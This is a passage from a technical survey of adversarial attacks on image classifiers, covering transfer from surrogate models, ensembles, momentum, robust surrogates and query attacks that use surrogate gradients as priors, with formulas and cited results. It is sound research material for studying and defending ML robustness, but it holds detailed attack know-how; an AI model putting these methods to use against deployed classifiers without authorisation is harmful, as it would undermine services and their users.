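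The formula for the gain shows why a small overlap between the two models' gradient signs can be enough for an attack to transfer. Suppose that all the entries of the target's gradient have the same size and that the two sign vectors have a cosine of 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees. The signs then agree on 52.5% of the coordinates, and the transferred step gains 5% of what the target's own signs would gain. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so two random sign vectors would typically have a cosine of only about 0.003, far below 0.05. A larger perturbation budget can make up for the small gain.

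Liu and colleagues used large perturbations, with a root-mean-square change per colour value of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas an l_∞ budget of 4/255 allows a change of at most 4. When they kept the root-mean-square change below 2, the perturbations still fooled the attacked model but did not transfer well. At larger distances the loss is no longer linear, and Liu and colleagues attribute transfer instead to the models' decision boundaries, which they found to be well aligned.

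They also found that a raw gradient step transferred better than a signed step with the same root-mean-square change. This agrees with the later transfer results for unsigned steps. However, fixing the root-mean-square change favours the raw step, as an l_2 budget does.

Targeted perturbations made on a single model almost never produced the chosen label on another model. Liu and colleagues therefore attacked several models at once, and a large share of the resulting perturbations did produce the chosen label on other models. Some also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier, even though the researchers did not know its model, training data or set of labels.

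### Why several models are better than one, and how to combine them

An idealised calculation shows why an ensemble helps. Suppose each second model's gradient has the right sign on 60% of the coordinates, all gradient entries have the same size, and the models make their errors independently. Averaging the gradients then takes a majority vote on the sign of each coordinate.

| Second models | Coordinates with the right sign | Gain, as a share of the target's own step |
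|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 20% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 30% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 37% |

Real models' errors are not independent. Adding a second model helps little if its gradients are nearly the same as the first model's, and gradients that point in opposite directions cancel out. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in attacks on object detectors and recommends choosing second models whose gradients are neither too similar nor too different.

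The attacker also has to decide which of the models' outputs to combine. Liu, Chen and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities. For a target class t and weights w_k that add up to 1, the objective, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also sets out, is to minimise

−log( Σ_k w_k p_{k,t}(x + δ) ) + λ‖δ‖

where p_{k,t} is model k's probability for the target class and λ sets the penalty for large perturbations.

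Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, compared attacks that average several models' probabilities, losses or logits. Averaging the losses is the same as averaging their gradients. They found that averaging the logits worked best across attacks and sets of models, and attributed this to the finer detail in the logits.

The derivatives suggest a more specific reason. With two classes, let m_k be the wrong logit minus the correct one in model k, and p_k its probability for the correct class. For an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, the gradients point along

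- Σ_k w_k (1 − p_k) ∇m_k when averaging losses,
- Σ_k w_k p_k (1 − p_k) ∇m_k when averaging probabilities,
- Σ_k w_k ∇m_k when averaging logits.

The next table shows how each rule divides the weight between two models, A and B, with w_A = w_B.

| Correct-class probability in A and B | Averaging losses | Averaging probabilities | Averaging logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.99 | 98% A, 2% B | 96% A, 4% B | 50% A, 50% B |
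| 0.01 and 0.99 | 99% A, 1% B | 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B |

In the second row, A is already wrong and B is still confident, but averaging the losses puts almost all the weight on A. The cause is again the vanishing gradient of confident models, which here leaves the models not yet fooled with little influence on the attack. Averaging the logits avoids this problem, though a model whose logits change more steeply than the others' can still dominate the gradient.

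Wu and colleagues changed each model's weight in the average during the attack, averaging after each update only over the models that the perturbation had not yet fooled. Together with a new rule for the step size, this lowered the score for an attack on two models in their competition from 41.00 to 39.82, where lower was better. The reweighting may therefore account for only part of the gain. Adding a third network to supply the starting point helped more, lowering the score of the fully tuned attack from 38.62 to 34.98.

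### Why more steps on one model can reduce transfer

Repeating the step makes an attack much stronger against the model that supplies the gradients, but can make it less effective against other models. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) traces this observation to early tests in which perturbations from the basic iterative method transferred less well than those from FGSM.

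Liu, Chen and colleagues compared one step along the normalised gradient with 100 updates of Adam, a general-purpose optimiser. The 100 updates fooled the network that supplied the gradients on every image, while the single step failed on 1% to 5% of images. But the single step transferred slightly better to other networks, which classified 17.6% of images correctly after the single step and 20.4% after the 100 updates, averaged over the 20 pairs of different networks. Most of this difference comes from perturbations made on GoogLeNet.

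The effect was clearer in experiments by Dong and colleagues. They made perturbations on four ordinary ImageNet networks, then tested the perturbations on those four and on three defended networks, which had been trained on perturbations made on other models. The table shows the average success rates.

| Attack | Attacked network | Other ordinary networks | Defended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 65.4% | 28.6% | 10.6% |
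| Repeated signed steps | 99.5% | 24.2% | 7.0% |
| Repeated signed steps with momentum | 99.5% | 52.4% | 17.0% |

The single step transferred better than plain repetition in 22 of the 24 pairs. The two exceptions both had Inception v3 as the target.

Dong and colleagues explain the pattern as overfitting. The attacker optimises the perturbation on a second model but needs it to work on the target, just as an engineer fits a network to training data but needs it to work on new data. A single step underfits because the loss is not linear over the whole step, while many steps overfit to the peculiarities of the second model.

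A two-pixel example shows how this can happen. Let the coordinates of δ be fractions of ε, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that a perturbation raises the target's loss by δ_1 + δ_2 and the second model's loss by

2δ_1 + δ_2 − 3δ_1δ_2

At the clean image, both gradients have the signs (+, +). The product term belongs only to the second model.

| Attack on the second model | Final δ | Rise in the second model's loss | Rise in the target's loss |
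|---|---|---|---|
| One step of ε | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Four steps of ε/4 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Four steps of ε/4 with momentum | (1, 0.25) | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Eight steps of ε/4 | (1, −1) | 4 | 0 |

After two short steps, the attack is at (0.5, 0.5), where the product term reverses the sign of the second gradient entry, so the attack lowers δ_2 from then on. Each update raises the second model's loss, but the target's loss stops rising and then falls. The product term does not affect the single step, which therefore fails on the second model but succeeds on the target.

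### Momentum

Momentum slows this adaptation to the second model. The method of Dong and colleagues, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), repeats

m_{t+1} = μ m_t + ∇_x L(f(x_t), y) / ‖∇_x L(f(x_t), y)‖_1

x_{t+1} = x_t + α sign(m_{t+1})

with m_0 = 0 and α = ε/T. Dividing each gradient by its l_1 norm keeps one unusually large gradient from outweighing the others. The decay factor μ determines how much earlier gradients count, and μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method.

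In the two-pixel example with μ = 1, the first reversed gradient cancels the two earlier ones on the second coordinate, so that coordinate stays still for one update and moves back only at the fourth update. The target's loss ends higher than without momentum, and the second model's loss ends lower. With eight steps of ε/4, the attack with momentum would reach (1, −0.75), so momentum delays the adaptation but doesn't prevent it.

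On the real networks, momentum more than doubled the average transfer rate and barely changed the success rate on the network whose gradients were used. Dong and colleagues attribute this to steadier directions and escapes from poor local maxima. Their attacks won both the targeted and untargeted attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference.

Later methods took gradients from more points. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) observes that MI-FGSM and two related methods accumulate gradients from different points and transfer better than the basic iterative method. It therefore proposes averaging the gradients at several points around the current one before each update. These points lie along the direction of the previous update's gradient.

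Longer attacks need not transfer worse when they use such additions. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested nine transfer attacks, none of which used plain repetition, at their usual number of iterations and at five times as many. All nine succeeded more often with the extra iterations, both on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on a robust one, where the gains ranged from 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points. The fall in transfer with more steps is therefore a weakness of plain repetition on one model.

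### Flat maxima over diverse models

A perturbation on a broad plateau of the second model's loss is more likely to transfer than one on a narrow peak, because a slightly different model may have its peak elsewhere. Suppose one perturbation gives a loss of 3 that falls to 0.5 a short distance away, while another gives a loss of 2 that never falls below 1.8 nearby. An attacker who knows the target exactly should choose the first, but the second is more likely to transfer.

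Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, turn this idea into a bound. The title refers to minima because they minimise the negative of the loss. Their result has the form

error of the attack on the targets ≤ its error on the second models + a penalty for sharpness + a penalty for the difference between second models and targets

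The usual theory of generalisation doesn't have this last term because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if, for example, the attacker has a ResNet-50 and the target is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

Their attack addresses all three terms. It uses second models with different weaknesses, and for each one it looks for a small extra change that undoes the attack as far as possible. It then raises the loss at those worst nearby points:

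maximise over δ the average over k of [ min over small n_k of L(f_k(x + δ + n_k), y) ]

In the example with two perturbations, the second would score better on this objective because its worst nearby loss is 1.8 instead of 0.5. Zheng and colleagues report clear gains over 23 earlier attacks, and both the flatness and the diversity of the models contributed. The bound gives an attacker limited assurance because it concerns the average over a distribution of targets, and its last term depends on targets the attacker cannot examine.

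Seeking flat maxima can also weaken an attack too much. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, compared loss surfaces and found that momentum led to high but narrow maxima, while averaging the gradients at random nearby points led to flatter but lower ones. Their method places each sample a random distance from the current image, in the direction given by the signs of the gradient at the previous sample. The samples therefore tend toward higher loss, and the attack reached regions that were both flat and high. With N samples, each update needs N gradients instead of one.

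### Robust or ordinary second models

An attacker can also improve transfer by choosing a different second model. Many adversarially trained networks are publicly available, and researchers disagree about whether an attacker should use one as the second model.

Early transfer attacks used ordinary second models and seemed strong even against defences. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that perturbations made on four ordinary networks had an average success rate of 82% against eight defences. Djilani and colleagues argue that such results came from large perturbation budgets and weak targets. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, their MI-FGSM perturbations made on an ordinary network fooled a robust Swin-L, a large vision transformer, on 0.56% of images, while white-box AutoAttack fooled it on 25.98%.

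They then replaced the ordinary second model with a robust one of the same architecture, a WideResNet-101-2. For two attacks that use several second models and also query the target, they added robust models to the set or replaced ordinary ones with them. The robust second models lowered the average success rate by 35.19 percentage points against an ordinary ResNet-50 but raised it by 6.42 points against four robust targets. One attack's success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%.

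To explain this, Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine between the models' gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust second models than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. By the formula for one step, better agreement in sign would give a larger gain. But the cosine is only a rough guide to sign agreement, and they measured it at the clean images, so it is less informative about the later steps of an attack.

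A defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one ranked second among the ImageNet models on RobustBench. However, several attacks that used ordinary second models fooled it more often than they fooled much lower-ranked robust networks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary component makes the defence vulnerable to these attacks.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied the same question on a larger scale, with nine attacks and 181 models. For their robust second models, they used the least robust, the median and the most robust of the defended models they had collected. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rates, averaged over the nine attacks.

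| Targets | Ordinary second models | Least robust | Median | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

On average, ordinary second models worked better against ordinary targets, and robust second models worked better against defended targets. AutoAttack, the closest of the nine attacks to ordinary PGD, followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, when run on ordinary second models, it added 90.6 points to the error of ordinary targets but only 1.6 to that of defended targets. When run on the median robust model, it added 10.6 points for ordinary targets and 12.8 for defended ones. With two weak attacks on ImageNet, however, ordinary second models did better even against defended targets.

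Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) came to a different conclusion in *Defense That Attacks*. They generated perturbations on four small ImageNet architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each.

| Second model | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

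Here, attacks that used adversarially trained second models did more damage to both kinds of target. The next table shows, for each of the three studies, how many percentage points an attack gains or loses when a robust second model replaces an ordinary one. The figures for Fenaux and colleagues use the median robust model.

| Study | Data | Attack budget | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
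| Djilani and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | −35.2 | +6.4 |
| Fenaux and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | −50.6 | +6.5 |
| Fenaux and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | −25.1 | +2.5 |
| Awad and colleagues | ImageNet | 16/255 | +6.3 | +34.9 |

All three agree that a robust second model is the better choice against a robust target. They disagree only about ordinary targets.

### How far the results can be reconciled

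The models described as "robust" in these studies differ widely in how robust they are. Awad and colleagues trained theirs at a budget of 2/255, and their four small second models kept between 7% and 14% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255. The least robust defended model in the first two experiments of Djilani and colleagues kept 25.32% at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Djilani and colleagues also contrast their "extremely robust" models with the mildly robust ones in some earlier work.

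The attack budget also differed. At 4/255, a strongly robust second model withstands many attacks that use its own gradients, and a perturbation that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on another model. Awad and colleagues attacked at 16/255, eight times their training budget, where their second models had little robustness left. The large budget probably also explains why their robust targets did so badly.

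They also used a different kind of attack. Each update combines momentum with integrated gradients, which accumulate the gradient at 20 points between a black image and the current one. They chose this attack because it transferred between architectures better than PGD, so their result may not carry over to PGD.

These differences could account for the disagreement, but nobody has tested them one at a time. Fenaux and colleagues' least robust defended model did worst against ordinary targets on both datasets, which does not support the idea that a less robust second model works better against such targets. Any benefit of slight robustness would have to occur below the range they tested. A direct test would train one architecture at several budgets between 0 and 8/255, then run PGD on each version to attack the same targets at both 4/255 and 16/255.

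It is also unclear whether the second model's degree of robustness matters against defended targets. Fenaux and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 models using ten more second models of increasing robustness and found correlations ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that robustness is not a significant factor. With only ten models, however, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, and the study could easily miss a real relationship of that size.

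Before computing any perturbation, the LGV attack trains the second model further at a high learning rate and without adversarial examples, which probably removes much of its robustness. When Fenaux and colleagues ran LGV on their most robust CIFAR-10 model, it added 89.5 points to the error of ordinary targets, almost as much as the 92.5 from ordinary second models. No other attack using the robust model added more than 27 points. This suggests that robustness itself, rather than the architecture or original training data, usually makes a strongly robust model a poor choice against ordinary targets.

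Awad and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes models rely on features that many models share, such as the head and legs of a bird, whereas ordinary models rely more on texture. Perturbing the shared features would then affect all kinds of target models. They support this with maps showing which pixels influenced the predictions for a few images, which illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

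An attacker who does not know whether the target is robust has to weigh the two possible mistakes. In one of the attacks that Fenaux and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, an ordinary second model produced error rates of 85.55% on ordinary targets and 15.68% on defended ones. The median robust model produced 29.82% and 29.47%. If q is the probability that the target is defended, the robust model is the better choice only when

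29.82(1 − q) + 29.47q > 85.55(1 − q) + 15.68q

which holds when q is above about 0.80. The corresponding figure for ImageNet is 0.78. With this attack, the ordinary second model is therefore the better guess unless the attacker is fairly sure that the target has a defence.

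## A second model's gradient as a starting guess for query attacks, 2019 to 2025

An attacker who only transfers perturbations has to guess which second model suits the target. If the attacker can also query the target, they can use a few queries to test whether a second model's gradient is useful, and more to correct it. Without that gradient as a starting point, query attacks need a great many queries, because a random direction reveals very little about a gradient with 150,000 entries.

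### Estimating a gradient from outputs

Suppose the attacker sees the target's output probabilities and can therefore compute the loss L for any image. Let g be the target's gradient at x, u a random direction of length 1 and σ a small distance. The slope of the loss along u is

u·g ≈ ( L(x + σu) − L(x) ) / σ

Each direction needs one query, plus one shared query for L(x). Measuring the slope along every pixel value in turn, with one query on each side, would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient of a 224 × 224 colour image, which has d = 150,528 values. The random gradient-free method (RGF) uses only q random directions and averages the results:

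ĝ = (1/q) Σ_i (u_i·g) u_i

PGD then runs as usual with ĝ in place of the true gradient.

The estimate is poor because the gradient's length is spread over so many dimensions. The squared cosines between g and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each random direction captures 1/d of the squared length on average. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that q perpendicular random directions capture q/d. With q = 50 and d = 150,528, that is 0.033%, or a cosine of about 0.018 between the estimate and the true gradient. On a linear loss with roughly normally distributed gradient entries, a signed step along this estimate takes 51 queries and gains only about 1.8% as much as a white-box step.

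If a second model's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gradient, it captures 0.1² = 1% of the target gradient's squared length without any queries to the target. Capturing as much with random directions would take about 1,500 queries per step.

### Mixing the guess with random directions

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, combined the two sources in the prior-guided random gradient-free method (P-RGF). A prior is information that the attacker has before making any queries, in this case the second model's gradient v, scaled to length 1. P-RGF tilts every search direction towards v:

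u_i = √λ v + √(1 − λ) r_i

where r_i is a random direction of length 1, perpendicular to v. A weight of λ = 0 leaves v out, and λ = 1 uses nothing else. The attack measures the slopes along these directions and averages them as before.

The best weight depends on c, the cosine between v and the true gradient. Cheng, Dong and colleagues chose λ to minimise the expected squared distance between the gradient and the estimate, after scaling the estimate to the best length. The result is

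- λ = 0 if c² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2),
- λ = 1 if c² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2),
- λ = (1 − c²)(c²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2c²dq − c⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1) in between.

With d = 150,528 and q = 50, the two limits are cosines of 0.0026 and 0.0256. A second gradient with a cosine of 0.1 is well above the upper limit, so the attack follows v alone and skips the 50 queries.

In 2021, Cheng, Wu and Zhu analysed a different estimator. It measures the slope along v itself and along q random directions, all perpendicular to v and to each other, then multiplies each direction by its own slope:

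ĝ = (v·g) v + Σ_i (u_i·g) u_i

No other combination of these directions is closer in angle to the true gradient. The expected share of the squared length that it captures is

c² + (1 − c²) q/(d − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 50/150,527, or 1.033%. The next table shows the results of both methods' formulas for other cosines, again with 50 random directions.

| Cosine c | Captured by v alone | 2019 weight λ | Captured, 2019 method | Captured, 2021 method |
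|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0004% | 0 | 0.033% | 0.034% |
| 0.01 | 0.010% | 0.011 | 0.036% | 0.043% |
| 0.02 | 0.040% | 0.025 | 0.047% | 0.073% |
| 0.1 | 1.000% | 1 | 1.000% | 1.033% |

The 2021 method captures more in every row, using one extra query. Its advantage is largest at mid-range cosines, where the 2019 method tilts all 50 directions towards v and so measures the slope along v repeatedly. In the last row, the random directions add only 0.03 percentage points, so skipping them uses queries more efficiently.

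### Measuring the cosine

The attacker doesn't know the true gradient, so P-RGF has to estimate the cosine c = v·g/‖g‖ from queries. One query along v gives v·g. For the length ‖g‖, the method measures the slopes along S separate random directions w_s. Since each squared slope is ‖g‖²/d on average,

‖g‖ ≈ √( (d/S) Σ_s (w_s·g)² )

If the root-mean-square slope along the random directions is 0.005, the gradient's estimated length is √150,528 × 0.005 = 1.94. A slope of 0.194 along v then means a cosine of 0.1 between v and the gradient.

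Cheng, Dong and colleagues estimated the gradient's length from ten directions and repeated the estimate only every ten updates, because the length changes slowly. The estimate is typically off by about 22%. This error matters little at a cosine of 0.1, where the weight would stay at 1 even if the true length were three times the estimate.

### How many queries the guess saves

Cheng, Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images under an l_2 budget that allows a root-mean-square change of about 8 per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale. The second model was a ResNet-152, and each attack could use up to 10,000 queries. The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack. In the last two rows, the attack draws random directions on a 50 × 50 grid and enlarges them to full size, which reduces the number of dimensions to search.

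| Search directions | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Mixed, fixed λ = 0.5 | 1,119 | 710 | 635 |
| Mixed, fixed λ = 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| Mixed, calculated λ | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Random only, coarse | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| Mixed, calculated λ, coarse | 649 | 250 | 232 |

With the calculated weight, the second gradient saved 43% of the queries on Inception-v3, 56% on VGG-16 and 61% on ResNet-50, the target most like the second model. Success rates were at least 98% on all three. The coarse grid alone also saved many queries, and adding the second gradient saved another 29% to 46%.

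A fixed weight lost most of the benefit. At λ = 0.5, every direction has a cosine of 0.71 with v, so the 50 queries mostly repeat one measurement. No fixed value suits the whole attack, because the second model's gradient became less aligned with the target's as the attack went on, so the calculated weight fell too. This declining alignment probably explains why the savings were modest compared with what a constant cosine of 0.1 would allow.

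The guess also helped against two defences that alter the image before classifying it. With a smoothed version of the second model's gradient, the success rate rose from 41.5% to 61.4% against JPEG compression and from 19.5% to 60.4% against random resizing and padding. Against a third defence, which removes noise, it rose by only about one percentage point.

A second model can reduce the number of queries much more if it is closely related to the target. Companies often publish a compressed version of a server model to run on users' devices. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) ran P-RGF on 19 such pairs, using the published model's gradient. The attacks needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries than without the published model, with larger reductions when the two models were more similar. As a defence, Hong and colleagues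 fine-tuned the published models to make them less similar to the server models. According to the paper's introduction, attackers then needed 2 to 10 times as many queries, but the abstract gives a factor of 10 to 100.

### When the attacker sees only the label

Some services return only the predicted class. A tiny change to the image almost never changes this label, so the attacker cannot measure slopes of the loss. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead measure R(θ), the distance from the image to the nearest point along direction θ that the target misclassifies. The attack looks for the direction with the smallest R, so it minimises the size of the perturbation instead of maximising a loss. PGD is used only as an optional first step, attacking the second model to supply the starting direction.

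Finding R(θ) takes a binary search along the ray, which needs about ten queries to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the search range. Measuring the slope of R along 50 random directions would therefore take about 500 queries. An earlier attack, Sign-OPT, avoids these searches. For each random direction u, it queries a single point at the old distance R(θ) in the slightly changed direction θ + σu. If the label is still correct, the boundary must be farther away in that direction, and u gets a weight of +1. Otherwise it gets −1. Sign-OPT uses the weighted sum of the random directions as the gradient of R. The weights give the sign of each slope but not its size.

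The natural guess is the gradient of R on the second model. Backpropagation cannot differentiate a binary search, but Ma and colleagues avoid the problem by using the margin M(θ, r), which is the correct logit minus the largest wrong one at distance r along θ. At the boundary, r = R(θ) and M = 0, and the implicit function theorem gives

∇R(θ) = −∇_θ M / (∂M/∂r)

The margin normally falls as the ray crosses the boundary, so ∂M/∂r is negative and ∇R points in the same direction as ∇_θ M. Without querying the target, the attacker finds the boundary on the second model by binary search and computes ∇_θ M there with one backward pass.

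One version of the attack, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats this guess like any random direction and gives it a weight of +1 or −1. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.002 with the gradient, so a guess with a cosine of 0.1 should get nearly 50 times as much weight. Even a perfect guess would give an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is only 1/√q, or 0.14 for q = 50.

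Prior-OPT therefore uses the signs, which take few queries, only to combine the random directions into a single vector w. It then measures the slopes of R along the guess and along w by binary search, and multiplies each vector by its slope. Each weight then reflects how useful its vector is, and the attack needs precise measurements along only two vectors instead of 50.

The main theorem gives the expected quality of this estimate. With s guesses that are perpendicular to one another, q vectors in all, and A the sum of the guesses' squared cosines with the true gradient, the expected squared cosine of the estimate is

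A + (1 − A)/(d − s) × ( 1 + (2/π)(q − s − 1) )

For one guess, this differs from the 2021 formula only in the contribution of the random directions, which is about 64% (2/π) as large because the attack uses signs instead of slopes. With 50 random directions and one guess whose cosine is 0.1, the estimate captures 1.02% of the gradient's squared length. The theorems imply expected cosines of about 0.015 for Sign-OPT, 0.028 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.101 for Prior-OPT.

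Ma and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the average l_2 size of the perturbation after a given number of queries, where smaller is better. Swin and ViT are vision transformers.

| Target | Attack | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Sign-OPT | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101 | Prior-OPT, one second model | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
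| ResNet-101 | Prior-OPT, five second models | 15.6 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Swin | Sign-OPT | 86.4 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 9.9 |
| Swin | Prior-OPT, one second model | 69.4 | 39.4 | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Swin | Prior-OPT, five second models | 37.7 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| ViT | Sign-OPT | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ViT | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| ViT | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

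On ResNet-101, Prior-OPT with one second model reached a smaller perturbation in 5,000 queries than Sign-OPT did in 10,000. On Swin, one second model helped much less, but with five, Prior-OPT again needed only 5,000 queries to beat Sign-OPT's result at 10,000. Several of the five were also transformers, so the gain may come from their similarity to the target as well as their number.

### An attack for a few hundred queries

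If the attacker can make only a few hundred queries, it may be better to follow the guess at first, without estimating anything. Park, Miller and McLaughlin, in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024), also assume that the attacker sees only the label. Their attack, SQBA, starts with the signed gradient of the second model and uses a binary search to move the result back towards the original image. Each update tries several of the second model's gradients, computed at different points between the image and an adversarial example, and keeps the one that brings the attack closest to the image while the target still misclassifies it.

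A line search then determines how far to move. SQBA treats a small step as a sign that the second model's gradient has stopped helping, and switches to an estimate from random directions. It never mixes the two, so it doesn't need a cosine.

Park and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the perturbation's l_2 length was at most 10% of the image's. With 100 queries, SQBA succeeded on 65.5% of ImageNet images against a VGG-16, using a ResNet-18 as the second model. The best of four other label-only attacks reached 11.4%. With 1,000 queries, the gap was smaller: 80.9% versus 40.8%.

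The comparison by Ma and colleagues supports this division of labour. Against the ViT, SQBA with a ConViT as its second model had an average perturbation of 12.9 after 1,000 queries, less than half that of Prior-OPT with two second models. After 5,000 queries, Prior-OPT had the smaller perturbation, 4.9 compared with 6.2 for SQBA. Their claim that Prior-OPT outperforms all the other methods in untargeted attacks therefore does not always hold for small query budgets.

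### When the guess is worthless or harmful

When the attacker can see the loss, a bad guess does little harm. If v is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, the slope along v is close to zero, and the 2021 estimator gives v almost no weight. If v points the wrong way, the slope is negative and the estimator reverses it. The expected share captured is at least q/d whatever the guess, so a useless guess wastes about one query in 51. This protects the quality of each estimate, but the convergence proof of Cheng, Wu and Zhu also assumes a smooth, convex function and no limit on the perturbation, and a network's loss inside a ball meets neither condition in general.

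Other methods use the second model differently but face the same risk. *Subspace Attack* (2019) uses the gradients of reference models as search directions for finite differences. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) uses the second model's loss values as a first estimate of the target's loss, then corrects that estimate with each query. The method automatically adjusts how much weight the first estimate gets, because a poor one could mislead the search.

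When the attacker sees only labels, checking the guess takes more queries, and the guess can make the attack worse. In theory, one guess improves on Sign-OPT if its squared cosine exceeds about 2/(πd), which is a cosine of only 0.002 in the running example. But this condition compares estimates made from the same number of vectors and leaves out the extra queries for binary search. Against the ViT, Prior-OPT with only a ResNet-50 started ahead of Sign-OPT but was behind it from 5,000 queries on. The guess may have become too inaccurate by then to justify the queries needed to measure it.

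Guidance from second models did more harm in targeted attacks. Against the ViT, Prior-OPT with two second models had an average perturbation of 12.7 after 20,000 queries, compared with 8.3 for Sign-OPT, which uses none. This is probably because a direction that leads to the chosen class on the target may lead to a different class on the second model, or to no error at all. Prior-OPT then computes its guess for whichever wrong class it finds on the second model. Prior-Sign-OPT, which gives the guess less influence, reached 7.5 with the same two models.

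The guess is also weak when the second model is ordinary and the target is robust, because their gradients tend to be poorly aligned. Park and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary GoogLeNet as the second model. After 1,000 queries, SQBA succeeded on 22.5% of images, compared with 22.1% for HopSkipJumpAttack, which uses no second model. Ma and colleagues used adversarially trained second models for such targets, and Prior-OPT with two of these models did best among the attacks they compared.

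## Adding a second model's gradient to a white-box attack: the guided attack of 2022

A second model's gradient cannot improve a single small white-box step, but it could help over many steps if the target's own gradient leads to a poor local maximum. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) built the Guided Projected Gradient Attack on this idea in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. They wanted to expose defences that look robust only because of gradient masking, and they examined label smoothing as one possible cause of this masking.

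### A network that seemed robust

Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing changes these targets to 1 − β + β/K for the correct class and β/K for each of the others, where K is the number of classes and β is the smoothing factor. Engineers use it to stop networks from becoming overconfident.

Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match these targets. The ideal gap between the correct logit and each wrong one is therefore

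log( (1 − β + β/K) / (β/K) )

In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Fu, Chen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different smoothing factors and recorded the approximate range of their logits. The recorded range is close to what the formula predicts.

| β | Target for the correct class | Target for each wrong class | Ideal gap | Observed range of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
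| 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited | −5.00 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.4 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

The network with β = 0.9 was not adversarially trained, but it seemed more robust to PGD than the adversarially trained networks in the same study. The next table shows its accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
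| None | 94.74% |
| One signed step of 2ε | 67.17% |
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.01% |
| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.83% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps | 6.86% |
| PGD with varied starting outputs, 20 restarts | 0.15% |
| PGD perturbations from an ordinary network | 8.15% |

Two of the standard warning signs appear here. A single step reduced accuracy more than 20 steps did, and perturbations from another network reduced it far more than the white-box attack did. An adversarially trained network in the same test kept 85.15% accuracy against the transferred perturbations, only 1.7 points below its clean accuracy.

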